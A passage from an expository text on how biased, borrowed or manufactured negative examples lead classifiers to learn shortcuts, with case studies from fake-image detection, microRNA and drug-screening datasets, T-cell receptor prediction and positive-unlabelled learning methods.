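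Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, analysed a detector that an earlier team had trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an older type of image generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN). On new test sets, the detector correctly classified about 99% of genuine photographs. It detected 63% and 59% of the images from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of those from two diffusion models and a version of DALL-E, which generate images differently.

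On those last three test sets, the detector answered "genuine" nearly every time, so its overall accuracy was about 52%, close to what guessing would give. Ojha and colleagues call "genuine" a "sink class" because it collects everything that doesn't look like the known fakes.

Ojha and colleagues found a likely marker by averaging the fine detail of 2,000 images from each source. The GAN images shared a regular pattern that was missing from both the diffusion images and the photographs. Inside the detector, ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while photographs and diffusion images were mixed in another. They suggest that it was easier for the detector to learn one pattern in the fakes than all the ways a photograph can look genuine. They did not test this by adding the pattern to photographs or removing it from fakes, so the detector's reliance on the pattern remains an inference.

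A badly placed threshold could also explain many of these mistakes, as it could for the combined classifier in the worked example. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that adjusting the threshold was an effective remedy for another ProGAN detector, which often labeled fakes from 15 unfamiliar test sets as real. But it notes that this detector's scores for photographs and diffusion images overlapped heavily, so no threshold could fully separate the two.

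Ojha and colleagues tested the explanation by choosing their detector's best threshold for each test set using that set's own labels. Average accuracy across all sets rose from 65% to 76%, but on one set of diffusion images it rose only from 51% to 63%. A much simpler method, which compared each image with its nearest neighbours in the feature space of an unmodified CLIP encoder, reached 91% on the same images. So the images contained usable differences that the trained detector had mostly failed to learn. The threshold explains some of the failure, and the missing-marker rule is a good explanation for much of the rest.

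The problem persists in recent detectors. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tested several models on 20,000 images, using a generator absent from their training data. The worst affected model, ResNet-18, lost 51.0 percentage points of accuracy on generated images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and generated images, fell by 25.7 points. Nearly all of that drop must therefore have come from generated images that it classified as human.

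The ProGAN detector had 360,000 negatives, so none of this came from having too few. They all came from one generator, which is a severe form of negative set bias.

Rajan and Lee (2025) nevertheless argue in *Stay-Positive* that a detector should call an image fake only if it contains traces of a generator, and should treat the lack of such traces as evidence that it is real. Their apparent defence of the missing-marker rule depends mostly on what the detector is for. They want to recognise images from a known family of generators, and the lack of that family's traces is the right reason to conclude that an image did not come from that family. It is a poor reason to certify the image as a genuine photograph, because a new type of generator may leave different traces.

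Their results support the narrower aim. They retrained the last layer of an existing detector so that features could count only towards "fake" and never towards "real". Average precision on images from FLUX, a newer generator in the same broad family, rose from 57% to 99%. The original detector had treated fine details as a sign of real photographs, and FLUX could reproduce those details.

They also describe the reverse case, in which a missing trace is evidence that an image is fake. Some of their real training images had been compressed in the WEBP format, while the fakes had not. A unit that detects WEBP traces could feed into a second unit through a negative weight. With a suitable constant, the second unit would switch on when the traces were missing, as in Hesse and colleagues' construction. A later unit could then classify an image as fake only if it had generator traces and no WEBP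 traces, so compressing a fake with WEBP would help to hide it.

Rajan and Lee hypothesize that a classifier can infer the label from what is missing, and they illustrate this with a toy network. Retraining the last layer made their detectors more robust to WEBP, but a detector trained without the WEBP images was more robust still. You'd expect this if the earlier layers had already turned the absence of WEBP into a "fake" feature, but it isn't proof, because those layers could also have learned other bad cues from the same images.

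### Presence and absence in animal learning

A learner may find a cue's presence easier to use than its absence. One example is the feature-positive effect, which Jenkins and Sainsbury described in pigeons in the late 1960s. Animals tend to learn faster when a distinctive feature marks the rewarded option than when it marks the unrewarded one. Researchers have reported similar results in people.

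In *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, eight pigeons had to tell patterns with a flaw in their colouring from patterns without one. Four birds got food for pecking at the flawed patterns and four for pecking at the perfect ones. Both groups had the same information, and all eight birds eventually learned the task, but those rewarded for pecking at the flawed patterns learned significantly faster (p = 0.029).

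The pigeon results are evidence only that a learner may treat presence and absence unequally. Pigeons don't learn by gradient descent, so neural networks may not have the same bias. If a network did, the missing-marker rule might take longer to learn, but the birds rewarded for pecking at perfect patterns show that a rule that takes longer can still be learned.

### Does the number of negatives matter?

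The worked example suggests that a classifier is most likely to learn a missing-marker rule when negatives are few and alike. Hesse and colleagues didn't test this, because they deliberately balanced their skin-lesion data, with 1,168 training images in total, and did not vary the number of negatives. No published experiment appears to have kept a large set of positives fixed, changed the number of negatives, and measured how much a classifier relied on a missing marker.

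The closest study is Hackstein and Bender's *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images. The hospital was a spurious cue, because one hospital supplied 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. They kept the positives at 100 and increased the negatives from 100 to 3,000, balancing the labels in each training batch.

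Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of tumour status and hospital was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It improved with a moderate surplus of negatives, then fell at 30 negatives per positive. Hackstein and Bender explain the improvement by saying that extra negatives can show that a cue is unreliable and help the network learn better features. They attribute the later fall to the difficulty of training on very imbalanced data.

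Positives are the scarce label in that study, whereas they are usually the plentiful one when a training set is built from curated positives. You could swap the label names, but then the experiment would vary the plentiful positives and leave the scarce negatives at 100. The study also measures overall reliance on the hospital, without separating the effect of its presence from that of its absence.

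Their calculation about small samples does apply to scarce negatives. If a feature is unrelated to the label and occurs in half of all examples, the chance that n examples of one label all have the same value for it is 2^(1−n). That is about 6% for five examples, so a network that can detect hundreds of irrelevant features would find several with the same value in all five. For 100 independent examples, the chance is negligible. If a marker appears in 96 of 100 negatives, as in the worked example, chance isn't a plausible reason. More likely, the negatives came from the same place.

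Research on anomaly detection is closer to the usual situation, because the builders have many normal examples, which serve as the positives, and a few known anomalies as negatives. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) found that an ordinary classifier with few labelled examples was vulnerable to new kinds of anomaly. It improved as the researchers added more kinds of anomaly to the training set, and eventually caught up with methods designed for the task. This supports the argument for varied negatives, but the researchers didn't test what the classifier was relying on.

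*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) looks for the rule its classifier learned, using coloured handwritten digits. Images counted as normal if the digit was red or a one, and every anomaly in the training set was blue. The researchers used a generator to alter test images until the classifier labelled them normal. The changes show which features had led the classifier to label an image anomalous. For unfamiliar anomalies, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight, the altered images did not look like normal ones. The researchers infer that the classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly and couldn't generalise to other colours. That fits a missing-marker rule, in which anything that isn't blue counts as normal.

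Adding known negatives can even make the problem worse. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that when the labelled anomalies resembled normal examples, training on them improved detection of similar anomalies but could greatly reduce detection of different ones. Hard negatives from a single source may therefore sharpen the classifier's boundary near those examples while making it more likely to accept negatives from other sources.

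## What happens when the negatives are borrowed or manufactured?

In many fields, people who build classifiers have no confirmed negatives. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* explains why this is common in biology. Researchers can prove that a drug acts on certain proteins, but they often can't prove that it has no effect on others. Two molecules that didn't bind in one kind of cell may still bind in another.

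So the builders have to get negatives some other way. They can sample at random from examples that nobody has recorded as positive, shuffle the parts of a positive until it should no longer work, or select decoys that resemble the positives in chosen properties but probably lack the target concept.

With any of these methods, some of the "negatives" may be positives. Biologists call these false negatives, but that term usually means a classifier's mistake, so "hidden positives" is clearer here. The safest way to avoid them is to choose negatives very different from the positives, but then a classifier can separate the two without learning the target concept.

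*AutoPeptideML* describes two datasets for recognising anticancer peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Both have the same positives, but one takes its negatives from a database of antimicrobial peptides, a category that overlaps with anticancer peptides, and the other uses random protein fragments. Models scored lower on the first. Its negatives may have been harder to tell from the positives, or some may have been anticancer peptides mislabelled as negatives, so that models were marked wrong for classifying them correctly. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

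### What shuffling leaves behind

Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky (2024), in *Benchmarking the negatives*, compared ways of making negatives for microRNAs, which are short RNA molecules that attach to longer messenger RNAs and reduce the amount of protein that cells make from them. They used six methods to build 15 negative sets and kept the same 3,517 positives throughout. Each positive was a microRNA and a messenger RNA that an experiment had caught bound together in human liver cancer cells. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on 500 features of each pair, such as binding energy and the frequency of different letter combinations in the messenger RNA. The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

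One method shuffles the letters of the messenger RNA. The invented sequence AUAUAUAU, for example, contains only two kinds of neighbouring pair, AU and UA. Shuffling it might produce AAUUUAUA, which has the same number of each letter but also contains the pairs AA and UU.

Classifiers trained on these shuffled negatives were 93% accurate. Most of their ten most important features described neighbouring pairs of letters, so they had largely learned to recognise scrambled sequences. With a shuffle that preserves the number of each neighbouring pair, accuracy fell to between 74% and 80%. A network that reads the whole sequence could still detect this shuffle from disruptions to longer patterns.

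Another option is to generate new sequences that preserve those longer patterns. *DNA sequence models of genome-wide Drosophila melanogaster Polycomb binding sites improve generalization* did this for stretches of fruit fly DNA that attract a group of gene-silencing proteins. Its generator chose each letter based on the previous four, using frequencies from the positives. Replacing the original negatives with 12 generated ones improved the model's results on an independent set of positives. But the test negatives were also generated, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising generated DNA.

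The same study also compared training on 12, 50 and 110 sequences of each class. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, was 34.6%, 34.8% and 34.9%, respectively. Adding examples made less difference than changing the kind of negative.

Even negatives from real experiments can differ from the positives in ways that make them easy to classify. Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky also used TarBase, a database that includes pairs experiments had labelled as not interacting. With negatives from the full database, the classifier was 81% accurate. When they kept only the negatives from liver tissue, to match the positives, accuracy rose to 95%. The task became easier because matching the tissue created a larger difference between the classes than the one it removed. Just 5% of the microRNAs in the liver set accounted for 90% of its pairs, compared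 with 33% of those in the positive set.

### Screening drugs without looking at the protein

Virtual screening uses computer programs to pick out molecules that might bind to a protein, so that chemists have fewer to test in the laboratory. DUD-E, a dataset widely used to train and test these programs, covers 102 proteins. Its positives are 22,886 "actives", molecules that experiments have shown to bind to one of the proteins. Its negatives are more than a million decoys.

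DUD-E used decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives. To avoid hidden positives, it ranked the candidates for each active by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. The remaining molecules were less likely to bind, but they also differed systematically from the actives in structure.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, investigated what convolutional networks learn from DUD-E. Each network's input was a three-dimensional grid showing the atoms of the protein and of the ligand, the molecule that might bind to it. Most of the actives had no measured position in the protein, so the researchers used the docking program AutoDock Vina to estimate each ligand's position.

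They trained a separate network for each protein, using half of its actives and 500 decoys, and tested it on the other half and 500 different decoys. The mean AUC was 0.98. Then they trained a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. These networks also had a mean AUC of 0.98, and the AUCs of the two networks for a given protein differed by only 0.001 on average.

In another test, they took the networks trained with the protein and removed it only from the test examples. The AUC changed by 0.0006 on average and by 0.027 at most, so the networks had hardly used the protein.

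This is a little less damning than it sounds. Each network dealt with only one protein, so it could in principle learn which ligands fit that protein without ever receiving its structure.

A stricter test trained the networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92. Protein information should matter here, because a ligand that binds to one protein may not bind to another. But the mean AUC was 0.80 whether or not the networks were given the protein. They could separate actives from decoys using the ligands alone, even for proteins they hadn't been trained on.

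### Similar actives and recognisable decoys

Chen and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. Analogue bias arises because molecules that bind to the same protein, or to related ones, tend to have similar structures, so a classifier can find actives by their resemblance to known actives. Decoy bias arises because the selection procedure gives the decoys recognisable features of their own.

The actives and decoys were easy to separate. A simple method that labels each ligand by its nearest neighbours in the training set had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins. For many proteins, a network trained on only five actives and five decoys also did well. Chen and colleagues cite another analysis of DUD-E, which found that every molecule heavier than 500 daltons was an active, so a classifier could label those molecules correctly by weight alone.

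To separate the two biases, they tested each protein's ligand-only network on the ligands of every other protein. For the protein TGFR1, 28 other networks had an AUC above 0.9. All 28 had been trained on proteins from the same broad family of enzymes, which suggests analogue bias. For the enzyme COMT, 11 networks had an AUC above 0.9, including the HIV integrase network at 0.998, although none of their proteins was closely related to COMT. Their training actives weren't especially similar to COMT's actives either, so decoy bias is the better explanation.

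Chen and colleagues then replaced the decoys in the test sets. For each protein, they docked the actives of the other 101 proteins and kept up to 50 from each with the best predicted fit. These borrowed negatives had not gone through DUD-E's decoy selection. The table gives the mean AUC of the ligand-only networks.

| Protein the network was trained for | Original decoys | Other proteins' actives |
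|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

In the last row, neither bias should help with the new negatives, and the average was exactly what guessing would give. The high figure that remains in the first row is due to analogue bias. Such a network can still be useful in practice, since a chemist may want more molecules like the known binders. But the figure doesn't show that the network has learned how a ligand fits a protein, which it would need to find a new kind of drug.

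The performance of the networks trained on ten proteins also fell nearly to chance when they were tested against the borrowed actives. Their mean AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.53 with the ligand alone and to 0.54 with the protein included.

Some of the borrowed actives could have been hidden positives, especially since the researchers chose the ones with the best predicted fit. Suppose a fraction f of the negatives are really positives, and the network scores them just as it scores known actives. The measured AUC would then be

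(1 − f) × true AUC + f × 0.5

For hidden positives alone to reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.53, f would have to be 0.9. But the networks trained for the same protein still had a mean AUC of 0.927 with this kind of negative. Under the same assumption, this means f can be at most about 0.15 on average, so hidden positives can't explain most of the drop.

Networks trained on other data scored far below 0.98 on DUD-E. Chen and colleagues tested two existing networks, Gnina and Pafnucy, both trained on the PDBbind database. Gnina was trained on ligand positions estimated by a docking program, and Pafnucy on measured positions. Their mean AUCs were 0.709 and 0.632, compared with 0.725 for Vina, the ordinary docking program.

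The shortcut can also hide whether a change to the model is useful. Chen and colleagues added information about water in the binding site for ten proteins, hoping to improve predictions. They found no detectable gain, but the networks already had an AUC of 0.98 without it.

### Giving a model only part of the input

The ligand-only network is a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of the input, which should not be enough for the task. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. To build SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, researchers showed people a caption and asked them to write a sentence of each kind. The contradictions are therefore manufactured negatives.

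In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, without the caption it was written about. The classifier chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. It couldn't check whether a sentence contradicted the caption, but it could learn the habits of the people who wrote the contradictions, who often used words such as "nobody" and "no".

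A good score from a partial-input baseline shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a model uses it, builders can train the model on the whole input and then remove part of the input when testing it, as Chen and colleagues did with the protein. If the predictions hardly change, the model wasn't relying on the missing part. If they change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may just be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

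A poor baseline score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Suppose people writing contradictions tended to reuse fewer words from the caption. A model could exploit this by counting the words the two sentences share, but a baseline given only one sentence couldn't detect it.

These checks are not routine in biology. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* applied a general auditing method to three applications relevant to medicine and found biases that researchers had not recognised.

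### Borrowing T-cell receptors

T cells find infected and cancerous cells using receptors that bind to epitopes, protein fragments displayed on a cell's surface. Predicting which receptors bind to which epitopes could help researchers interpret immune responses to infections, vaccines and tumours. Databases record many pairs that bind but few that don't. According to *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity* (Gfeller, Racle and Roessner, 2026), the few confirmed negatives are often unrepresentative as well, because they include pairs that differ from a binding pair by a single mutation in the receptor or epitope.

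Researchers often borrow receptors to use as negatives from repertoires, which are large collections of receptors sequenced from people's T cells. Nobody knows what most of these receptors bind to, but very few are likely to bind to any particular epitope. Gfeller and colleagues therefore consider the risk of hidden positives small. Vandoren, Van Deuren and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery*, are more concerned about this risk for epitopes that provoke a strong response in many people.

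Source confounding is the bigger problem. Studies can differ in how often certain genes occur in the receptors they report, and these genes affect the length and composition of the part of the receptor that touches the epitope.

*On TCR binding predictors failing to generalize to unseen peptides* describes an extreme case in which the positives and the borrowed negatives shared no sequences for a key part of the receptor. Models could therefore get many test examples right by memorising those sequences and ignoring the epitope, and their scores were almost perfect. The AUC was about 0.55 when the negatives were made by reassigning receptors to different epitopes and the test epitopes were absent from training. This test changed both the negatives and the epitopes, so the negatives don't account for the whole gap.

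### Swapping the pairs

Reassigning receptors in this way produces shuffled negatives, also called swapped negatives. If a receptor binds to epitope A, the builders pair it with epitope B and label the new pair negative. Vandoren and colleagues argue that this prevents a model from using differences between the sources of the positives and negatives, because both come from the same pool. But a receptor may bind to more than one epitope, so some swapped pairs could be hidden positives. Gfeller and colleagues consider this risk limited too.

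Their main objection is that swapping leaves other patterns for a model to learn. Suppose a database contains 1,000 receptors, 900 of which bind to epitope A, 50 to B and 50 to C. Swapped negatives for B come from the other 950 receptors, so about 95% of them bind to A. A model could recognise most of B's negatives by learning what receptors that bind to A look like, and classify everything else as binding to B.

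This is the missing-marker rule again. It would work well on a test set with the same mixture of swapped negatives, but it would accept nearly every receptor in a patient sample, where very few bind to A.

Swapping doesn't necessarily remove source confounding either, because the receptors known for different epitopes often come from different studies. It also produces a test set unlike the samples people need to search, since every receptor in it is known to bind one of a few dozen well-studied epitopes. Gfeller and colleagues therefore advise against using swapped negatives for testing and prefer ordinary repertoires, ideally from the same study and donor as the positives. The best negatives would come from sorting the T cells in a single sample by whether they bind to the epitope, then sequencing both groups in the same way.

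The two reviews agree on most of the facts but emphasise different dangers. Swapping helps against the trace that most worries Vandoren and colleagues, at least when the receptors have similar origins. But Gfeller and colleagues have the stronger argument about testing, because a test should estimate how a model will perform on real samples.

Misleading tests may have led researchers to overestimate the field's progress. Gfeller and colleagues count nearly 50 machine-learning tools that predict binding directly from sequences. Many were reported to work for epitopes with no known receptors, but later benchmarks couldn't confirm this. Poor negatives are only part of the explanation, because there are also very few positives to learn from. Only 79 epitopes have at least 50 known receptors with both protein chains sequenced.

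### Testing on somebody else's negatives

To see how much a model depends on its negatives, researchers can keep the positives fixed and test it on negatives made by another method. Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky did this with the microRNA sets, after leaving out the sets with the most obvious biases. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 82%.

One classifier was trained on TarBase negatives from experiments in which researchers increased the amount of a microRNA and measured which genes responded. The table shows its results on two other negative sets.

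| Test negatives | Accuracy | Positives missed | Negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a shuffled microRNA | 78% | 20% | 24% |
| Molecules from the same experiment, never found bound together | 55% | 20% | 70% |

The classifier found positives equally well in both tests. But it accepted most of the negatives in the second, so a builder who ran only the first would have missed this.

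Binding energy seems to explain much of the difference between the sets. To make a negative pair, the researchers used a program to find the place on a messenger RNA where the microRNA would bind most strongly. In some methods the program searched only a short fragment, and in others it searched a much longer stretch. A longer stretch contains more possible binding sites, so the program tends to find stronger matches. The classifier can then learn a difference in binding energy that comes from the length of the search.

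Even a small difference in how the negatives were generated affected performance. Two of the negative sets used the same microRNAs and messenger RNAs, but when there were several possible binding sites, one set included the site with the lowest energy and the other included a site picked at random. Classifiers trained on either set did significantly worse when tested on the other.

However, sets made from artificial sequences were about as hard to classify as those made from real ones, and some classifiers trained on artificial negatives worked well on real ones. Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky suggest that this was because their features described the interaction between the molecules more than the sequences. A model with access to the raw sequences might have distinguished the artificial ones more easily.

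*NetTCR-2.1* reports a similar dependence for T-cell receptors. It compared swapped negatives with negatives from an experiment by the company 10X Genomics. A network trained with only one kind of negative did well against further examples of that kind but worse against the other kind.

Ta and Stokes (2025), in *The importance of negative training data for robust antibody binding prediction*, discuss a study by Ursu and colleagues on antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to foreign molecules. The study found that the composition of the negative set affects both what a model learns and how well it generalises. Ta and Stokes suggest that carefully designed negatives may be key to more robust models.

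### When a mixture of negatives fails

If each method of producing negatives leaves a different trace, one solution is to combine them. A shortcut that identifies shuffled sequences won't identify borrowed ones, so training on both should make the target concept more useful to the classifier. This worked in *NetTCR-2.1*, where the network trained on both swapped and experimental negatives performed best overall.

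Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky got the opposite result. Their model, trained on a balanced mixture of all their kinds of negative, failed to classify the negatives correctly. They attribute this to each method having biased its negatives in a different way, which left no consistent pattern that separated all the negatives from the positives.

This suggests that more varied negatives don't always help. In the earlier worked example, varied negatives made the missing-marker rule useless, but the classifier also had a true cue that stayed reliable. The microRNA features may not include a cue that good. The researchers had also required every negative to have a plausible match in the region most important for binding, which removed one of the easier ways to recognise a non-binding pair.

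Hidden positives could have made things worse. One of the methods labels a pair negative if both molecules appear in the same experiment but no available dataset records them as bound together. Some of those pairs may bind even though no one has observed it.

It's still surprising that the model failed so badly. A classifier made of decision trees can learn different rules for different kinds of negative, so it should have been able to use at least some of the traces it had used before. Perhaps it had too few examples of each kind. If the mixture was the same size as the positive set and drew equally on all 15 sets, each set would have supplied only about 230 negatives. Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky give no figures for this experiment, so it deserves less weight than their main results.

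If the result holds up, it also casts doubt on the accuracies of 74% to 85% that classifiers reached with most of the separate sets. A classifier that had learned a general rule for microRNA binding from one set should have been able to learn it from the mixture too.

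## Can a classifier learn from positives alone or with unlabelled data?

A team that doesn't trust its borrowed or manufactured negatives can train on its positives alone or on positives and unlabelled examples together. Neither option automatically removes shortcuts, because curated positives still reflect how people chose them.

### Labelled positives in an unlabelled pool

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) sets out the standard approach to positive-unlabelled learning. Its example is TCDB, a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Elkan and Noto point out that a biologist asked for proteins that aren't involved could only answer "all other proteins". But a general protein database also contains some proteins that belong in TCDB and haven't been added yet, and the classifier was meant to find them.

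Let y = 1 mean that an example is positive, and s = 1 that it carries a label. Only positives get labels. Write e(x) for the chance that a positive with features x got one. Then

p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 and s = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | y = 1, x) p(y = 1 | x) = e(x) p(y = 1 | x)

A classifier trained to separate labelled examples from unlabelled ones estimates the chance that an example x is labelled. Its builders want p(y = 1 | x), the chance that the example is positive. If e(x), the chance that a positive example gets a label, were the same constant c for every positive, they could divide the classifier's output by c to get p(y = 1 | x). Elkan and Noto call this assumption "selected completely at random". It would hold if TCDB's curators had chosen their entries at random from all the proteins that qualified.

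Under this assumption, ranking examples doesn't require knowing c, because dividing by a constant preserves the order. To get probabilities, Elkan and Noto estimate c as the classifier's average output on held-out labelled examples. In a simulation where 20% of the positives had labels, their estimate was 0.193. But *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) notes that this estimator assumes every labelled example has features that make it certain to be positive. If an example's features make it only 50% likely to be positive, the correct output is c/2, which pulls the average below c.

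Elkan and Noto tested the approach on 2,453 records from TCDB and 4,906 random records from the general database SwissProt. In earlier work they had searched the SwissProt records by hand and found 348 that belonged in TCDB. A classifier trained with all the true labels had an AUC of 0.9912. Treating every SwissProt record as negative gave 0.9895. Counting each as partly positive and partly negative, with weights calculated from c, gave 0.9899.

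These apparently excellent results come from a test in which 88% of the positives were TCDB records like those in the training set. With a threshold that let through 100 false positives, the weighted method found 92.4% of all positives, but that could include as few as 135 of the 348 hidden ones, which were the ones a curator would want.

### How curation turns an artefact into evidence

Curators don't choose which positives to label at random. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of sharp and blurred photographs, and each photograph has a 50% chance of showing the target concept. Curators prefer sharp pictures, so they label 80% of the sharp positives and 10% of the blurred positives.

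| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being positive | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e(x), the chance that a positive got a label | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a photograph carries a label | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Estimate after dividing by 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The divisor 0.45 is the true share of positives with labels, so the error doesn't come from a bad estimate of c. Sharpness tells you nothing about the concept here, yet the classifier now treats it as strong evidence. No other constant would help, because the first estimate would still be eight times the second. The ranking is wrong too. (Elkan and Noto's own estimator would give about 0.36 in this case, and dividing by that produces a "probability" of 1.11 for the sharp photographs, which might at least alert someone.)

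A lemma in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes the same distortion in the labelled set. An input x is e(x)/c times as common among the labelled positives as among all positives. Sharp photographs are therefore 1.8 times as common in the labelled set as among all positives, and blurred ones are 0.2 times as common.

Labelled and unlabelled data can't reveal this mistake without further assumptions. Perhaps half of the blurred photographs are positive and curators labelled a tenth of those, or perhaps 11% are positive and curators labelled 45% of those. Either way, about 5% of blurred photographs have a label, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. More generally, Bekker and colleagues point out that a missing label can mean a low chance of being positive or a low chance of being labelled.

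The origin of the unlabelled pool also matters. If a dog owner's positives and pool both come from the same phone, with all its unsorted photographs as the pool, the camera is no longer a cue because both sets share it. The cue would remain if the pool were a stock library, whether the owner called the library "unlabelled" or "negative".

### Estimating the error without negatives

To train a network on positives and unlabelled examples, builders need a way to estimate its average loss, which statisticians call the risk. Let π be the share of positives in the population. The risk is

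R = π × (loss on positives) + (1 − π) × (loss on negatives)

There are no known negatives for the second term. The obvious substitute is to treat the whole pool as negative, but then the network is penalised for accepting the hidden positives. In 2014 and 2015, du Plessis and colleagues showed how to correct this. The pool is a mixture of positives and negatives, so subtracting the positives' contribution leaves the negatives':

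(1 − π) × (loss on negatives) = (loss on the pool, treated as negative) − π × (loss on positives, treated as negative)

The labelled positives supply the last term. Suppose 40% of the pool is positive, and a classifier accepts 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. It accepts 39% of the pool, which would be a 39% error rate if the whole pool were negative. Subtracting the accepted positives, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, leaves 0.03 for the accepted negatives. Adding the missed positives, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, gives the correct total error of 7%. Researchers call the estimator unbiased because it is right on average over repeated samples.

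A flexible network can exploit the subtraction. It can memorise the labelled positives, accept those, and reject everything in the pool. In the same example, the estimated error would then be 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −40%, which is impossible. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by not letting the estimated contribution of the negatives fall below zero:

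R = π × (loss on positives) + max{0, (loss on the pool, treated as negative) − π × (loss on positives, treated as negative)}

They demonstrated the problem by training a small network to separate even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. With the unbiased estimator, the training risk became negative, while the test risk stopped improving and ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives. The non-negative estimator gave the lowest final test risk of the three.

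In larger experiments on four datasets, Kiryo and colleagues used 1,000 labelled positives and treated the whole training set as the pool. The non-negative method beat ordinary training with a few hundred genuine negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. This matters for anyone with many positives and few negatives. Earlier theory, which they cite, predicts that the unlabelled pool is likely to be the better choice when

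π/√(number of positives) + 1/√(size of the pool) < (1 − π)/√(number of negatives)

The builders also need to know π. Kiryo and colleagues tried values up to 20% too low or too high and found that underestimates did more harm than overestimates. A slight overestimate sometimes helped, which they attribute to the method moving further from the version that overfits.

How people collect the unlabelled pool can also make π wrong. If they label 200 of the 400 positives among 1,000 examples and remove those 200, positives make up 25% of the remaining pool instead of 40%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls this "internal label shift" and proposes a calibration for algorithms that expect a pool with no labelled positives removed.

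The unbiased and non-negative estimators both assume that the labelled positives are a representative sample of all positives. If curators chose mostly sharp photographs, the estimators subtract too many sharp positives from the unlabelled pool's contribution and too few blurred ones, so the loss still penalises the network for accepting blurred positives. Preventing the estimate from going negative doesn't correct this.

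### Correcting for selective labelling

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes random labelling as the most widely used and most restrictive assumption in this field. Bekker and colleagues replace it with a weaker assumption, that the chance of an example being labelled can depend on its features. They call this chance, written e(x), the propensity score, a term from causal inference.

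If e(x) is known, a simple reweighting of the labelled examples corrects the training loss. A labelled example with e = 0.1 represents ten positives, nine of which are unlabelled and so are treated as negatives. The example therefore gets a weight of 10 as a positive, and a copy of it gets a weight of −9 as a negative, to cancel the nine mistakes. In general the weights are 1/e and 1 − 1/e, and Bekker and colleagues prove that the resulting risk estimate is unbiased. In the photograph example, dividing by the right propensity in each case gives 0.40/0.80 and 0.05/0.10, which both equal 0.5.

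The correction can't help with a kind of positive that never gets a label, because 1/e is then infinite. It also depends on good estimates of e. Each positive adds an error proportional to

1 − e/ê

where ê is the estimate. If the true propensity is 0.4, doubling it gives an error of 0.5, while halving it gives −1, so guessing too low is worse.

Usually nobody knows e(x), so the builders have to assume something about it. Bekker and colleagues assume that labelling depends on fewer features than the classifier uses, and that the builders know which ones. If a sick patient's chance of being diagnosed depends only on their income, not on their scan, then all sick patients with the same income have the same chance of a label. The builders can then apply Elkan and Noto's method within each income group, but they need a further assumption to find the constant for each group.

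With many features, the groups become too small. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit a classifier and a propensity model together. Their algorithm estimates how likely each unlabelled example is to be positive, refits both models using those estimates, and repeats until the models stop changing.

They tested it on eight datasets, ranging from 683 examples to more than half a million. To each they added up to four artificial yes-or-no features that set the chance of a label between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method ranked significantly better on AUC than two methods that assume random labelling, and than treating unlabelled examples as negative. Treating unlabelled examples as negative sometimes beat the methods that assume random labelling. Those methods are designed to label the right share of examples positive, so if they choose the wrong region, they produce false positives as well as missing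 true ones.

This experiment favoured the new method because the researchers specified which features affected the labelling. A team could do the same if it knew that its curators preferred sharp photographs, but teams usually haven't noticed the preference behind a shortcut. The assumption also fails when curators pick the most obvious cases, because the features that make a case obvious are largely the ones the classifier needs.

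Estimation can go wrong even when the assumption holds. According to *PUe* (2026), the joint fitting method can estimate propensities near 1 for labelled examples and near 0 for unlabelled ones. Each labelled example then represents only itself, so the correction has almost no effect.

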